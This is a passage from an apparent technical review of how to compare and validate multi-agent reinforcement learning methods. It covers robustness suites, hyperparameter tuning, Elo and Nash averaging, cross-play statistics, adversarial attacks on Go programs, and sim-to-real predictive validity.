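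*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) compares a much larger range of training methods, 17 robust and six standard, under 273 perturbation configurations. The library covers the kinds of disturbance in Robust-Gymnasium, as well as delays in sensing and acting. All 14 of its tasks appear to have a single learner, so the results are only indirect evidence about teams.

Some of the results resemble those of Li and colleagues. Robust methods had an advantage of 10.3 points on a normalised scale under the mildest disturbances, but only 5.1 under the most severe. Methods didn't reliably do best against the disturbances they were designed for. For example, one designed to resist false observations was also the best of the online methods at coping with disturbed actions. Combinations of disturbances did more damage than any single one, cutting the scores of two of the strongest methods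 to less than half their normal level.

Chen and colleagues also found a serious fault that the success rate did not reveal. Two methods trained a robot arm to open a drawer, and both succeeded about 99.6% of the time under changed conditions. But one stayed within its safety limit on joint movements in 84% of episodes, while the other never did.

Delays especially hurt a simulated hopping robot, which lost about two-thirds of its score because it fell when its corrections came late. In a team, one agent's late action would also change what its partners have to respond to, but neither suite's published experiments measure that effect.

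## Comparing training methods fairly

Someone choosing a policy to use only needs to know how well that policy plays, even if it came from a lucky training run. A researcher recommending a training method needs to know what the method usually produces, because other people will run it with other seeds. Singh's ten agents differed only in seed, yet some were much stronger than others. Judging the method therefore requires more training runs, because more test games would only make the estimate of each agent's strength more precise.

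A training method can rank first just because researchers spent longer tuning its hyperparameters. Li and colleagues found that changing one hyperparameter often mattered more than changing the training method.

Picking the best of many runs also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose a researcher tries 50 configurations that are all equally good, with a true average exploitability of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.06 across seeds. With three seeds per configuration, each measured average has a standard error of about 0.035. The lowest of the 50 averages will typically be about 0.22 by luck, but ten new runs of that configuration would average about 0.30. A fair comparison therefore requires similar tuning effort for every method and fresh seeds for measuring the chosen configurations.

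### Families of methods for zero-sum games

Rudolph and colleagues designed their 7,000 training runs along these lines. They compared seven methods for two-player zero-sum games with hidden information.

Fictitious play repeatedly trains a best response to the average of all its earlier policies. Its representative was neural fictitious self-play (NFSP).

Double oracle also collects best responses, but trains each new one against an equilibrium mixture of the policies found so far. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, so the learner adds scissors. The equilibrium among all three is to play each equally often. Nothing beats that mixture, so the process stops. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is the version for neural networks.

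Regret minimisation methods such as CFR shift probability towards actions that would have done better in the past. ESCHER is a version that uses neural networks.

Policy gradient methods adjust the network directly to make actions that turn out better than expected more probable. Three of the seven methods were generic policy gradient methods, namely PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent (MMD). The seventh, R-NaD, is a related but less standard method that changes the rewards to discourage a policy from moving too far from a reference policy, which it updates from time to time.

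Researchers adapted the first three families to neural networks because plain self-play can cycle, while the original algorithms provably approach an equilibrium. In the neural versions, however, every step of fictitious play or double oracle requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem, and sampled versions of CFR can give a network very noisy feedback.

MMD had already done well in some of these games. At each decision, its new policy solves

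$$\pi_{\text{new}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{a}\pi(a)\,q(a)-\alpha\,D(\pi\,\|\,\rho)-\tfrac{1}{\eta}\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})\Big]$$

where q(a) is the estimated value of action a, D measures how much two policies differ, and α and η are settings that the researcher chooses. The first term seeks reward. The second keeps the policy close to a reference policy ρ, often uniform play, and the third prevents large changes in a single update. Rudolph and colleagues noticed that PPO and PPG have parts that do much the same three jobs. They suspected that PPO had a poor reputation in these games because researchers had tuned it badly.

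The most likely cause was the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly training rewards randomness. Seven popular libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default, but in the experiments, values between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the lowest average exploitability. Becoming predictable usually doesn't hurt a policy in a single-player game, but in most of these games it makes the policy easy to exploit.

### The 7,000-run comparison

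The comparison used the five games with exact exploitability described earlier. For each game and method, the researchers drew 50 configurations at random by multiplying most default settings by a power of two between one eighth and eight. They trained each configuration with three seeds. They then took the five configurations with the lowest average exploitability and trained each again with ten new seeds:

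$$5\times7\times50\times3=5{,}250\qquad\text{and}\qquad5\times7\times5\times10=1{,}750$$

Every run lasted 10 million steps and used a network of the same size. Most of the code came from existing public implementations, which reduced the risk of accidentally handicapping a rival method.

None of the specialised methods outperformed the generic policy gradients. PPO, PPG and MMD were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO found an equilibrium on some seeds in classical Dark Hex, where a deterministic strategy always wins, but did badly in the other three board games. Its median configuration had an exploitability of at least 0.98, out of a maximum of 1, in all four board games. Training each of PSRO's best responses for 20 times as many episodes made the results worse, presumably because it left time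 for fewer best responses.

Direct matches gave similar results. The researchers selected policies for these matches by exploitability and added a near-equilibrium policy computed by discounted CFR.

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have proved that generic policy gradients are better. Four of the games are similar, and they tested only one version of each specialised family, although dozens of variants exist, especially of PSRO. Preliminary experiments suggested that all the methods keep improving after 10 million steps, so a method that learns slowly at first might catch up. The weaker methods might also have good settings outside the range the researchers searched.

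Methods can be tuned unequally even when each is given the same number of configurations. The search for the policy gradients centred on an entropy coefficient of 0.05, taken from earlier work on MMD that included two of the five games. NFSP's search centred on settings from an example for Leduc poker. The researchers, two of whom had helped to invent MMD, expected the rival methods to do worse, so they asked readers to scrutinise the tuning and published every setting.

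### Later tests of the result

To find out why R-NaD had done badly, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, replaced its rule for updating the network with PPO's but kept its changing reference policy and modified rewards. In the larger games, this closed much of the gap between R-NaD and their own policy gradient method, also called NashPG. In Kuhn and Leduc poker, it could make R-NaD worse. R-NaD's problem in the larger games was therefore mostly its update rule, but tests on only the tiny games would have suggested that the rule was not at fault.

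Yu and colleagues gave every method a similar training budget and five seeds in their main comparison. NFSP and PSRO trained their best responses with PPO but often learned more slowly than NashPG. Yu and colleagues' tuning was less thorough than in the 7,000-run study, as they chose one regularisation strength using Kuhn and Leduc poker and then applied it in all the other games.

Newer policy gradient methods have since improved on the original scores. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) addresses a problem with PPO, which evaluates an action by what happened afterwards. That outcome depends partly on later random choices. In a single-player game this randomness fades as the policy settles down, but an equilibrium policy often has to stay random. The paper's method, VRPO, averages over the later choices instead of relying on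 the ones that occurred. In three of the five games, its exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of four tuned policy gradient baselines, with five seeds each.

Those baselines also beat the scores in the 7,000-run study, but they had more training. Each baseline run lasted about 4.1 million games, and a game of abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe takes at least five moves, so a run in that game had at least twice as many steps as one in the 7,000-run study. Farina worked on both studies, so VRPO is not a fully independent check. It also wasn't tested against any of the specialised families in these games.

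The right resource to hold equal also depends on which one is limited. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) train a network to imitate the game's rules, then train the policy in that imitation. They agree that well-tuned policy gradients do very well when simulation takes little computing. They compare methods at an equal number of moves in the real game, and on that measure their method learned faster early in training. It would suit a case where each real interaction is slow or expensive, even if it used more computing.

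Other work has improved the specialised families without testing them against the strongest competing methods. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) compared new versions of CFR with NFSP, two older policy gradients and two earlier CFR methods, but not with PPO. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) improved how double oracle weights a newly found strategy. An existing version resets all strategies to equal weight whenever a new one is added, while the new version gives the added strategy the weight it would have had if it had been available from the start. If two existing strategies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one gets 3, the player uses the three strategies 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 of the time instead of equally. With a suitable setting, this lowered exploitability, but the test games included Kuhn and Leduc poker and none of the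 five larger games.

Two studies of takeover auctions give reasons for caution about policy gradients. In *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026), a basic deep policy gradient method stopped improving at an exploitability of about 0.37, averaged over five seeds. Rudolph and colleagues tested a claim that covers only methods that, like MMD, also keep the policy random and limit each update. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) compared nine methods but tuned the learning rate only for the policy gradients, because they are sensitive to it, and used recommended settings for the other neural methods. A win for policy gradients under those conditions would be weak evidence that they are better.

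Kalogiannis and Farina added some theoretical support in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, which proves that a regularised policy gradient method converges in games with hidden information. The evidence so far justifies including a well-tuned PPO in any comparison of this kind, but it doesn't show that PPO would beat the best current version of every other family of methods.

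### How a copy changes the ranking

Most games are too large to compute exploitability exactly, so researchers often compare methods by playing their policies against each other. The resulting averages depend on which policies are included. Suppose policy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by one point, so every policy has an average score of zero. Adding a copy of C, which draws with C and matches its results against A and B, raises B's average above zero and lowers A's below zero, even though neither policy has changed.

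| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against copy of C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1/3 |
| B | −1 | – | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| C | 1 | −1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of C | 1 | −1 | 0 | – | 0 |

B is now first and A is last, although no policy has changed and A still beats B every time. A researcher can unintentionally shift a ranking like this by entering several similar versions of one method. Cycles also make tuning harder, because a setting that improves results against one rival may worsen them against another.

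Elo ratings have the same problem. The system gives each player a rating r and predicts that player i beats player j with probability

$$\hat{p}_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

Elo sets the ratings so that each player's predicted total of wins matches the actual total. If policy A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, all three get the same rating, and Elo predicts a 50% chance in every match. If a copy of C is added and draws count as half a win, B's rating is about 92 points above C's and A's is about 92 below. Elo then gives B a 74% chance of beating A, even though B always loses to A.

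Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, examined a cycle, known from earlier work, among three Go programs: Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one using its value network and the other its policy network. They also tested multidimensional Elo, an extension of the Elo rating system. Its simplest form gives each program two extra numbers, a and b, and adds a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>j</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>a<sub>j</sub> to the difference in ratings between programs i and j. This term can favour A over B, B over C and C over A at the same time.

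| Match | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The extension predicted all three correctly, but it has more parameters to fit to the data. It uses three numbers per program, and the full comparison had only eight programs, or 28 pairs.

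Elo can also fail when there is no cycle. If A has 10 to 1 odds of beating B, and B has 10 to 1 odds of beating C, Elo must give A 100 to 1 odds of beating C, but real odds may not multiply this way. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) distinguishes transitive games from games that fit Elo's arithmetic. It also notes that players have observed cycles in StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II.

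### Nash averaging and alpha-Rank

Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed, reduces the influence of duplicate policies by weighting the opponents. It treats the table of results as a game in which two players each choose a policy and receive the score from the table. It finds an equilibrium and scores each policy by its average result against the equilibrium mixture. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads weight most evenly across policies.

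In the example with the copy, the equilibrium gives A and B a weight of one third each and splits the remaining third between C and its copy. All four policies score zero, so adding the copy does not change the ranking.

A score of zero for everyone can also hide large differences in ordinary skill. The cyclic adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. If each of those wins were certain, Nash averaging would give all three a score of zero. Equal scores are a reasonable measure of whether any of them is safe from the others, but not of how well each plays Go.

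The same method can rank agents on a set of tasks, with one player choosing the agent and the other choosing the task. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that the equilibrium may put all its weight on a few tasks, so most of the data doesn't affect the result. Because copying a task doesn't change the result either, evaluators can't specify that one task matters more than another. The paper adds that multidimensional Elo, unlike Nash averaging, can still be manipulated by adding copies of agents.

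Another method, Alpha-Rank, models a population whose members all use the same policy. Occasionally one member switches to another policy at random. If the new policy beats the old one, it can spread until everyone uses it. A policy's score is the share of time the population uses it.

In the original cycle, C replaces A, B replaces C and A replaces B, so each policy gets a third of the time. Once C has a copy, two policies can replace A, so A lasts half as long. If the stronger policy always takes over, B gets 40% of the time and the other three get 20% each. Alpha-Rank represents the cycle, but a copy can still change its ranking. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* notes that researchers who use Alpha-Rank to compare agents across tasks must also put the scores on a common scale. The choice of scale may affect the outcome.

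No single number can fully describe a cycle in which each entry beats the next. Publishing the full table of results lets readers see which entries beat which and check whether a ranking depends on near-identical entries.

### Pairings that share a seed

Comparisons of cooperative methods have a different statistical problem. Ten training runs make 45 possible pairs but only ten independent samples, because a run that produces a poor partner lowers the score in all nine of its pairings.

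Suppose each seed raises or lowers every cross-play score it takes part in by a fixed amount. Treating the pairings as independent then makes the standard error too small by a factor of

$$\sqrt{S-1}$$

where S is the number of seeds. With ten seeds, the true uncertainty is three times what the researcher reports, so a difference that looks convincing could easily be chance.

In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a corrected estimate of the error and noted that earlier papers on zero-shot coordination had calculated it differently. Wolski and colleagues applied the corrected estimate by pairing each seed with only one other seed of the same implementation. Eight seeds then form four separate pairs, and no run affects more than one result.

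Wolski and colleagues had one implementation in which three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker policies, and they warn that these seeds would take part in too many pairings if every seed played every other. But a randomly drawn pair has a 64% chance of including a weak seed whether every seed plays every other or the seeds are split into separate pairs, so the expected average is the same. Separate pairs do give a more reliable error estimate. A researcher could also keep the average over all pairs, which uses more of the data, and calculate its uncertainty by resampling whole seeds.

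An average can also be a score that no pair of policies gets. In the button game, two separately trained policies score either 1 or 0, depending on whether they learned the same convention, but the average is about 0.5. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores in Yokai also tended to fall into several clusters. A small number of seeds can miss a cluster. If one run in ten learns an unusual convention, there is a 43% chance that none of eight runs will learn it. A plot of individual scores would be more informative than the average alone.

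Discarding weak runs changes what the average measures. Wolski and colleagues dropped the 11 implementations whose policies scored below 5 on average when paired with copies of themselves, to avoid mistaking incompetence for a clash of conventions. Their result describes how well competent implementations work together. A company deciding whether to adopt the method would also want to know how often implementations are competent, and only half were in this study.

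### Baselines and tasks for cooperative methods

Poor tuning has also made simple methods look weak in cooperative games. Forkel and colleagues used ordinary PPO in Hanabi, changing little except the entropy coefficient, which they set to 0.05. Separately trained policies then worked together almost as well as copies of the same policy, and their cross-play scores beat those of every specialised method in the comparison. In *Overcooked*, cross-play could keep improving up to a coefficient of 0.50, while earlier studies had used at most 0.1. Making the policies always choose their most probable action after training often recovered the reward lost to randomness.

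The recipe failed in Yokai, where a coefficient high enough to make every seed reach the same policy also made that policy extremely poor. Forkel and colleagues therefore recommend searching a much wider range of coefficients and measuring both self-play and cross-play at each one.

The choice of games can favour a method as much as the choice of settings can. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers rely too much on SMAC and a simulated football game. In both, a team of learners faces opponents with fixed policies, so a method can do well by learning to beat those opponents. Three of the 11 methods they examined had previously been tested only on SMAC.

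Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the 11 methods on tasks without opponents. In one, two agents must stand side by side and push a large box at the same time. In others, robots deliver shelves in a warehouse or agents open locked rooms by standing on pressure plates. Many methods regarded as the best on SMAC or football did worse than standard ones on some of these tasks. Because a small gain may not be worth a much longer run, they also report training times, which papers often omit. They used fewer training steps on some tasks than earlier studies had, which could disadvantage methods that learn slowly but end up better.

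### Choosing a small set of tests

Running a wide range of tests is expensive, especially when some involve people. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh et al., 2023) develops a way to pick a few tests that give nearly the same scores as the full set. The method is meant for choosing a policy to release, so it doesn't matter whether a good policy came from a lucky seed.

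The method, RPOSST, starts by running a small group of existing policies through every test. Write A<sub>ij</sub> for the result of policy j on test i, and σ<sub>i</sub> for the weight of test i in the full set. RPOSST looks for a few tests, with new weights σ̂<sub>i</sub>, that keep the error

$$\Big|\sum_i\hat{\sigma}_iA_{ij}-\sum_i\sigma_iA_{ij}\Big|$$

small for every policy. If A, B, C and the copy of C were four test opponents with equal weight, the tester could drop the copy and double the weight of C. Any policy that does equally well against C and its copy would get exactly the same score from three opponents as from four.

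The tester will use the small set on policies that don't exist yet, and may later change which tests matter most. Morrill and colleagues give the example of a racing game whose designers might later want either an aggressive driver or a polite one. RPOSST therefore treats the choice of tests as a game against an antagonist. In each round, the program proposes some tests and weights, then draws N combinations of a policy and a set of target weights. The antagonist picks the k combinations with the largest errors, and the program adjusts its proposal to reduce those errors. Setting k equal to N minimises the average error, while setting k = 1 and N = 100 minimises the error in something close to the worst case.

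In experiments with a toy racing game, data from poker competitions and the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, RPOSST could identify good policies with far fewer tests. The guarantee assumes that future policies behave like mixtures of the ones used to choose the tests. A policy from a new training method may have a weakness that none of the earlier ones had, and RPOSST may have dropped as redundant the test that would have revealed it.

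## When a result in a game is evidence about a real setting

A fair comparison shows which training method does best in a particular game with particular co-players. People usually want to know how a policy will behave in a real setting, such as with customers or in traffic. How much evidence the game result provides about that setting depends on the claim they want to make.

### Three claims that need different evidence

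A company that trains a delivery robot in a simulator may claim that the robot will work in real buildings. This is a claim about one policy, and the way to check it is to run that policy in real buildings. Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, suggest using a policy's success rate in simulation to estimate the probability that its real success rate exceeds some threshold. This first requires real trials of earlier policies to learn how simulated and real scores are related.

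A researcher may claim that a method that outperforms others in the simulator also outperforms them outside it. Checking this requires testing several methods in both settings. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) separates this question from how realistic a simulator looks and from whether policies trained in simulation work on robots. A crude simulator could still rank methods correctly.

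Whether policies still work on real robots is separate from whether they keep the ranking they had in simulation. Suppose three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in simulation. If they succeed 45%, 40% and 35% of the time on real robots, they have transferred badly but kept their order. If the real figures are 91%, 93% and 95%, all three policies work, but their order is reversed.

The direct evidence that a kind of failure seen in a game will also appear outside it would be seeing the failure there. Otherwise, researchers have to identify its cause in the game and show that the same cause operates in the real setting. Success rates can't show this, because equal rates may have different causes. A robot arm might fail a fifth of the time in simulation because it misses the object, and a fifth of the time in reality because it drops the object. Yang and colleagues therefore record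 types of failure separately and propose comparing the robot's movements in the two settings as well as its success rates.

### Measuring predictive validity

The claim about winning methods depends on the testbed's predictive validity, or how well its scores match those in the setting of interest. The usual measure of whether the order matches is Spearman's rank correlation, which for n methods without ties is

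$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d<sub>i</sub> is the difference between method i's rank in the testbed and its rank in the setting of interest. Identical orders give 1, and exactly reversed orders give −1.

Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* recommends it as a check on the level of scores, but it only measures how close the relationship is to a straight line. The robots whose success rates all halved would get a perfect correlation of 1, so the paper's other measures are still needed.

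Rank correlation also treats a swap between two nearly equal methods like a swap between a good one and a bad one. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) proposes the mean maximum rank violation to correct this. For each method, the tester takes the pairs that include it and that the testbed ordered wrongly, and finds the largest difference in real score among them. The measure is the average of these differences across all methods, so it is zero when the testbed orders every pair correctly.

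Robotics researchers have found correlations between success in simulation and success in the real world as low as 0.18 and as high as 0.91. Kadian and colleagues raised the lowest of these to 0.84 by changing the simulator's settings, and *WorldComposer* (2026) reports the highest.

A correlation based on few entries can be very uncertain. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, discuss a contest for language-model agents with a public leaderboard and a hidden final test. Among 20 entries in the planning track, the public and hidden rankings had a correlation of 0.69, even though average scores fell by 11.3 points. Among 13 entries in the execution track, the correlation was −0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.64 to 0.45, so the leaderboard there could have been moderately useful or seriously misleading. Both rankings came from benchmark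 tasks, so neither shows how the agents would do in real use.

### Four methods in Hanabi

The Hanabi results described earlier can serve as a worked example. The table ranks four methods by inter-seed cross-play and by their scores with the bots trained on human games.

| Method | Rank in cross-play | Rank with human-trained bots | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy training | 1 | 4 | 9 |
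| Off-Belief Learning, level 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Plain self-play | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times14}{4\times15}=1-\frac{84}{60}=-0.4$$

Cross-play scores put four of the six pairs in the wrong order. The mean maximum rank violation is 5.7 points in a game with a maximum of 25, so some of the errors were large. The pair ordering implies a negative relationship, but the Pearson correlation is about +0.2 because plain self-play is far behind in cross-play and also fairly weak with the bots.

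Results from four methods are enough to show that a higher cross-play score doesn't guarantee a higher score with these bots. High-entropy training had the highest cross-play score, but it scored about eight points lower than level 4 Off-Belief Learning when paired with the bots. Both bot scores have standard errors below 0.2, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

Four methods are too few to show how strong the relationship is in general. Ordering them at random would give a correlation of −0.4 or lower 9 times in 24, and perfect agreement once in 24. Two of the four are also versions of the same method, so the sample isn't varied. Adding the programs that four language models wrote from the rules alone moves the correlation to −0.05. Replacing the human-trained bots with the convention-following bot gives the original four methods a correlation of +0.4, although all of them play badly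 with it.

Chirra and colleagues describe high inter-seed cross-play as necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with strangers. That is reasonable for a method whose policies can't work together at all, but using cross-play scores to narrow down a list of methods would have failed here. All four language models' programs scored lower than level 6 Off-Belief Learning in cross-play but higher when paired with the human-trained bots, so a tester who kept only the top three methods in cross-play would have discarded them.

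The bots are also only stand-ins for people. Dizdarević and colleagues checked them by pairing them with networks trained only to imitate human moves. The pairs generally played well, which suggests that the bots kept the conventions in the recorded games. But the bots and the imitation networks learned from the same games, so the check can't show how a person would react to an unfamiliar partner.

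### A comparison with human rankings

*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared how five training methods ranked in two *Overcooked* kitchens when paired with people and with three kinds of artificial partner: ordinary self-play policies, bots that imitate people, and partners from the paper's own toolkit. The toolkit trains partners with extra rewards for particular events in the game, so that they develop different habits, and then selects partners that each require a different response.

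The table gives the rank correlation with the human results. The plain self-play method came last with every kind of partner, including people, so the table also gives the correlation without it.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring, all five methods | Without self-play | Counter Circuit, all five methods | Without self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policies | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
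| Imitation bots | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Including one method that everyone agrees is bad can make a test look much more predictive than it is for choosing among the serious candidates. The toolkit's partners did best, but the toolkit's designers ran the comparison, and it covered only five methods in two kitchens.

Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, plan another direct check. In their version of a moon-landing game, one partner controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters. They intend to rank four training approaches by cross-play and then by play with people. More participants would make each approach's score more precise, but the correlation between the two rankings would still be calculated from only four approaches.

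### The argument from easy to hard

Some arguments from games to real systems don't use correlations at all. Tseng and colleagues argue from their experiments with Go programs roughly as follows:

1. Go ought to be a favourable place to achieve robustness. Programs play far better than people, an opponent has a limited set of legal moves each turn, and the game is adversarial by design, so playing well doesn't conflict with resisting attack.
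2. Three natural defences still failed against newly trained adversaries.
3. Robustness in open-ended real applications will therefore probably be even harder to achieve.

Go is easy only in some respects. Its rules are fully specified, and the defence against the cyclic attack is easy to explain to a novice. But the number of possible positions is enormous, and the opponent works against the program throughout the game. A warehouse robot that meets a situation it can't handle can often stop and wait for help, while a Go program must keep playing or lose. Robustness is probably easier to achieve in Go than in a household full of strangers, but not easier than in every real task. A lift controller, for instance, faces far fewer situations.

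Whether the defences failed depends on the standard. Tseng and colleagues use three: a program should avoid game-losing blunders that a person wouldn't make, an adversary that beats it should take a lot of compute to train, and the program should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching longer. None of the defended programs met the first standard. The defences made some progress on the second. The separately trained adversary, which rarely beat the nine-round program at 4,096 visits, had used 1,401 GPU-days when its training levelled off. That might be enough protection against an attacker with a small budget.

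The experiments also covered only programs trained mainly by self-play. Tseng and colleagues name PSRO and DeepNash, a system that learned the board game Stratego, as untried alternatives. PSRO and R-NaD, the learning method behind DeepNash, did poorly in the 7,000-run comparison described earlier, so there is no strong reason to expect either to solve the problem.

One objection to applying the Go results to real systems is that real attackers get fewer tries. The researchers could query the frozen program's network on any position, as often as they liked, while an online service can limit queries and suspend accounts. These restrictions make it harder to find an attack but do less to stop one found elsewhere. An attack that works 2.5% of the time, as the original cyclic adversary did against the transformer program, has a 22% chance of working at least once in ten independent tries and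 a 92% chance in a hundred. A human expert could also reproduce several of the newer attacks, so an attacker may not need a trained network. Limits on queries help least when the attacker can download the system and practise in private.

Developers can also patch real systems. KataGo's developer did this repeatedly, and in February 2024 added positions from two of the new adversaries to the program's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary that beat the May version. But they also found that defending against a known attack takes few resources compared with finding one, and they suggest defences that keep updating while attacks are under way. Patching could therefore succeed where the defender sees attacks early and can tolerate the first few losses, which a Go server can do but a car maker may not be able to.

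The objection that a human supervisor would catch a failure is stronger in some settings than in others. KataGo's estimated chance of winning can stay close to 100% until just before it loses a large group, so the estimate can't serve as a warning. An amateur watching the board could see the danger and step in. Supervision of this kind requires someone who is watching, understands the failure and has time to act, which is much less likely when a decision takes a fraction of a second.

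Despite these objections, the Go results support the modest conclusion that developers can't assume a very capable system with a standard defence is robust. The results can't be used to estimate how often a particular real system will fail.

### The argument from shared structure

Another argument is that the game and the real setting pose the same strategic problem, so the same thing will go wrong in both. For example, two cars from different companies that meet at a narrow gap may have no way to agree on which goes first, much like the players in the lever game.

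Some evidence suggests that results carry over between similar tasks. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) predicted robot policies' held-out scores on one benchmark from their scores on another. Scores on the two benchmarks for two-armed robots predicted each other well, as did scores on the two for one-armed robots. But this is evidence only about predicting one benchmark from another, and the benchmarks may share simplifications that real kitchens and factories lack.

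The argument also requires a correct diagnosis of the problem in the game. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows how easy it is to get this wrong. In its guessing game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. The number is always odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button she presses. Bob sees the bulb and has to name the animal. Policies trained separately failed when paired because Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his training partner used. This looks like a clash of conventions, but the game needs no convention, since Bob can always work out the animal from the number. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

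Gessler and colleagues suspected the same cause in *Overcooked*. They trained ten policies by self-play, then repeated the training with episodes that started from situations collected in games between different policies. Each policy still trained only with itself, so two policies could not develop a shared convention. The table gives scores in the three kitchens where policies had struggled with partners from separate runs.

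| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Forced Coordination, the gap between self-play and cross-play almost disappeared. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the failures in *Overcooked* came from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible conventions. The evidence is weaker in Coordination Ring, where cross-play scores doubled but 60% of the original gap remained. Anyone who used the old results to predict that household robots would develop clashing conventions would have relied largely on the wrong cause.

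Even if the diagnosis is correct, the argument can fail because the game leaves out something that matters in the real setting. Real drivers have traffic laws, indicators and hand signals, any of which might settle who goes first at the narrow gap. Researchers can test whether such an omission matters by adding the missing feature to the game and checking whether the policies still fail.

Other omissions make a game too easy. In a review of adaptability, Hu and colleagues note that in real deployments the number of agents may change, goals may shift and agents may not act in step. *Overcooked* studies usually change the partner but keep the same kitchen, whereas a household robot would meet new people in new homes. Zhang and colleagues changed both the partner and the goal positions in a simple foraging game, where two agents score by going to the same one of two goals. All the methods did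 well with familiar partners and goal positions. One method, trained by self-play with many goal positions, coped with new positions. When the partner was new as well, it scored only about half as much as a method that had also trained with varied partners.

How much detail a simulator needs depends on what is being tested. Participants from driving companies made this point in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), and said that shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are difficult or costly to reproduce. Crude graphics may be good enough for testing which of two cars gives way, but not for testing whether a car notices a pedestrian at dusk.

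### Why a pass usually tells less than a failure

A single failure shows that a policy is not robust in a game, but passing tests shows robustness only in the situations tested. In Cramped Room, the simplest *Overcooked* kitchen, the ordinary self-play policies of Gessler and colleagues scored 259 when paired with themselves and 257 in cross-play, an almost perfect result. But when people played in the same kitchen with policies from an earlier project and left plates on several counters, those policies stood in corners or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion.

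An invented example shows how this affects conclusions about real use. Suppose half of all policies would be reliable in the real setting. For each of three tests, the table gives the chance that a result supports the right conclusion.

| Test | Unreliable policies that fail it | Reliable policies that fail it | Chance that a failing policy is unreliable | Chance that a passing policy is reliable |
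|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 5% | 92% | 70% |
| Faulty simulator | 60% | 50% | 55% | 56% |
| Very demanding | 99% | 50% | 66% | 98% |

A failure in the ordinary test is strong evidence, but a pass is weaker evidence because the test misses many unreliable policies. For example, *Mind the Gap!* (2021) found that some failures of a small self-driving car appeared only on the physical car, not in simulation. It recommends using the real car to repeat tests that passed in simulation, starting with those in which the driving network was least certain.

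Failures lose this advantage when the simulator causes them. Kadian and colleagues mention agents in a hide-and-seek game that exploited errors in the physics to "surf" on top of obstacles. A hider's loss to a surfing seeker doesn't show that it would lose to a pursuer who can't surf. Simulator errors can also produce false passes. In Kadian and colleagues' own experiments, simulated robots took shortcuts by sliding along walls, whereas the real robot stopped on contact.

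A pass can be the stronger evidence when the test is harsher than real use, as in the table's last row. If a Go program withstood many newly trained adversaries, each with more computing power and more tries than any likely attacker, that would be good evidence it could withstand weaker attackers in the same game. Whether the result applies outside Go would still depend on what the game leaves out.

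## Evidence from robots and road traffic

Outside the simulator, motors respond late, cameras misjudge positions, and the other drivers on a road are people. Hardware trials are slow, so researchers often test only one or two policies on real machines, too few to check whether policies rank in the same order there as in simulation.

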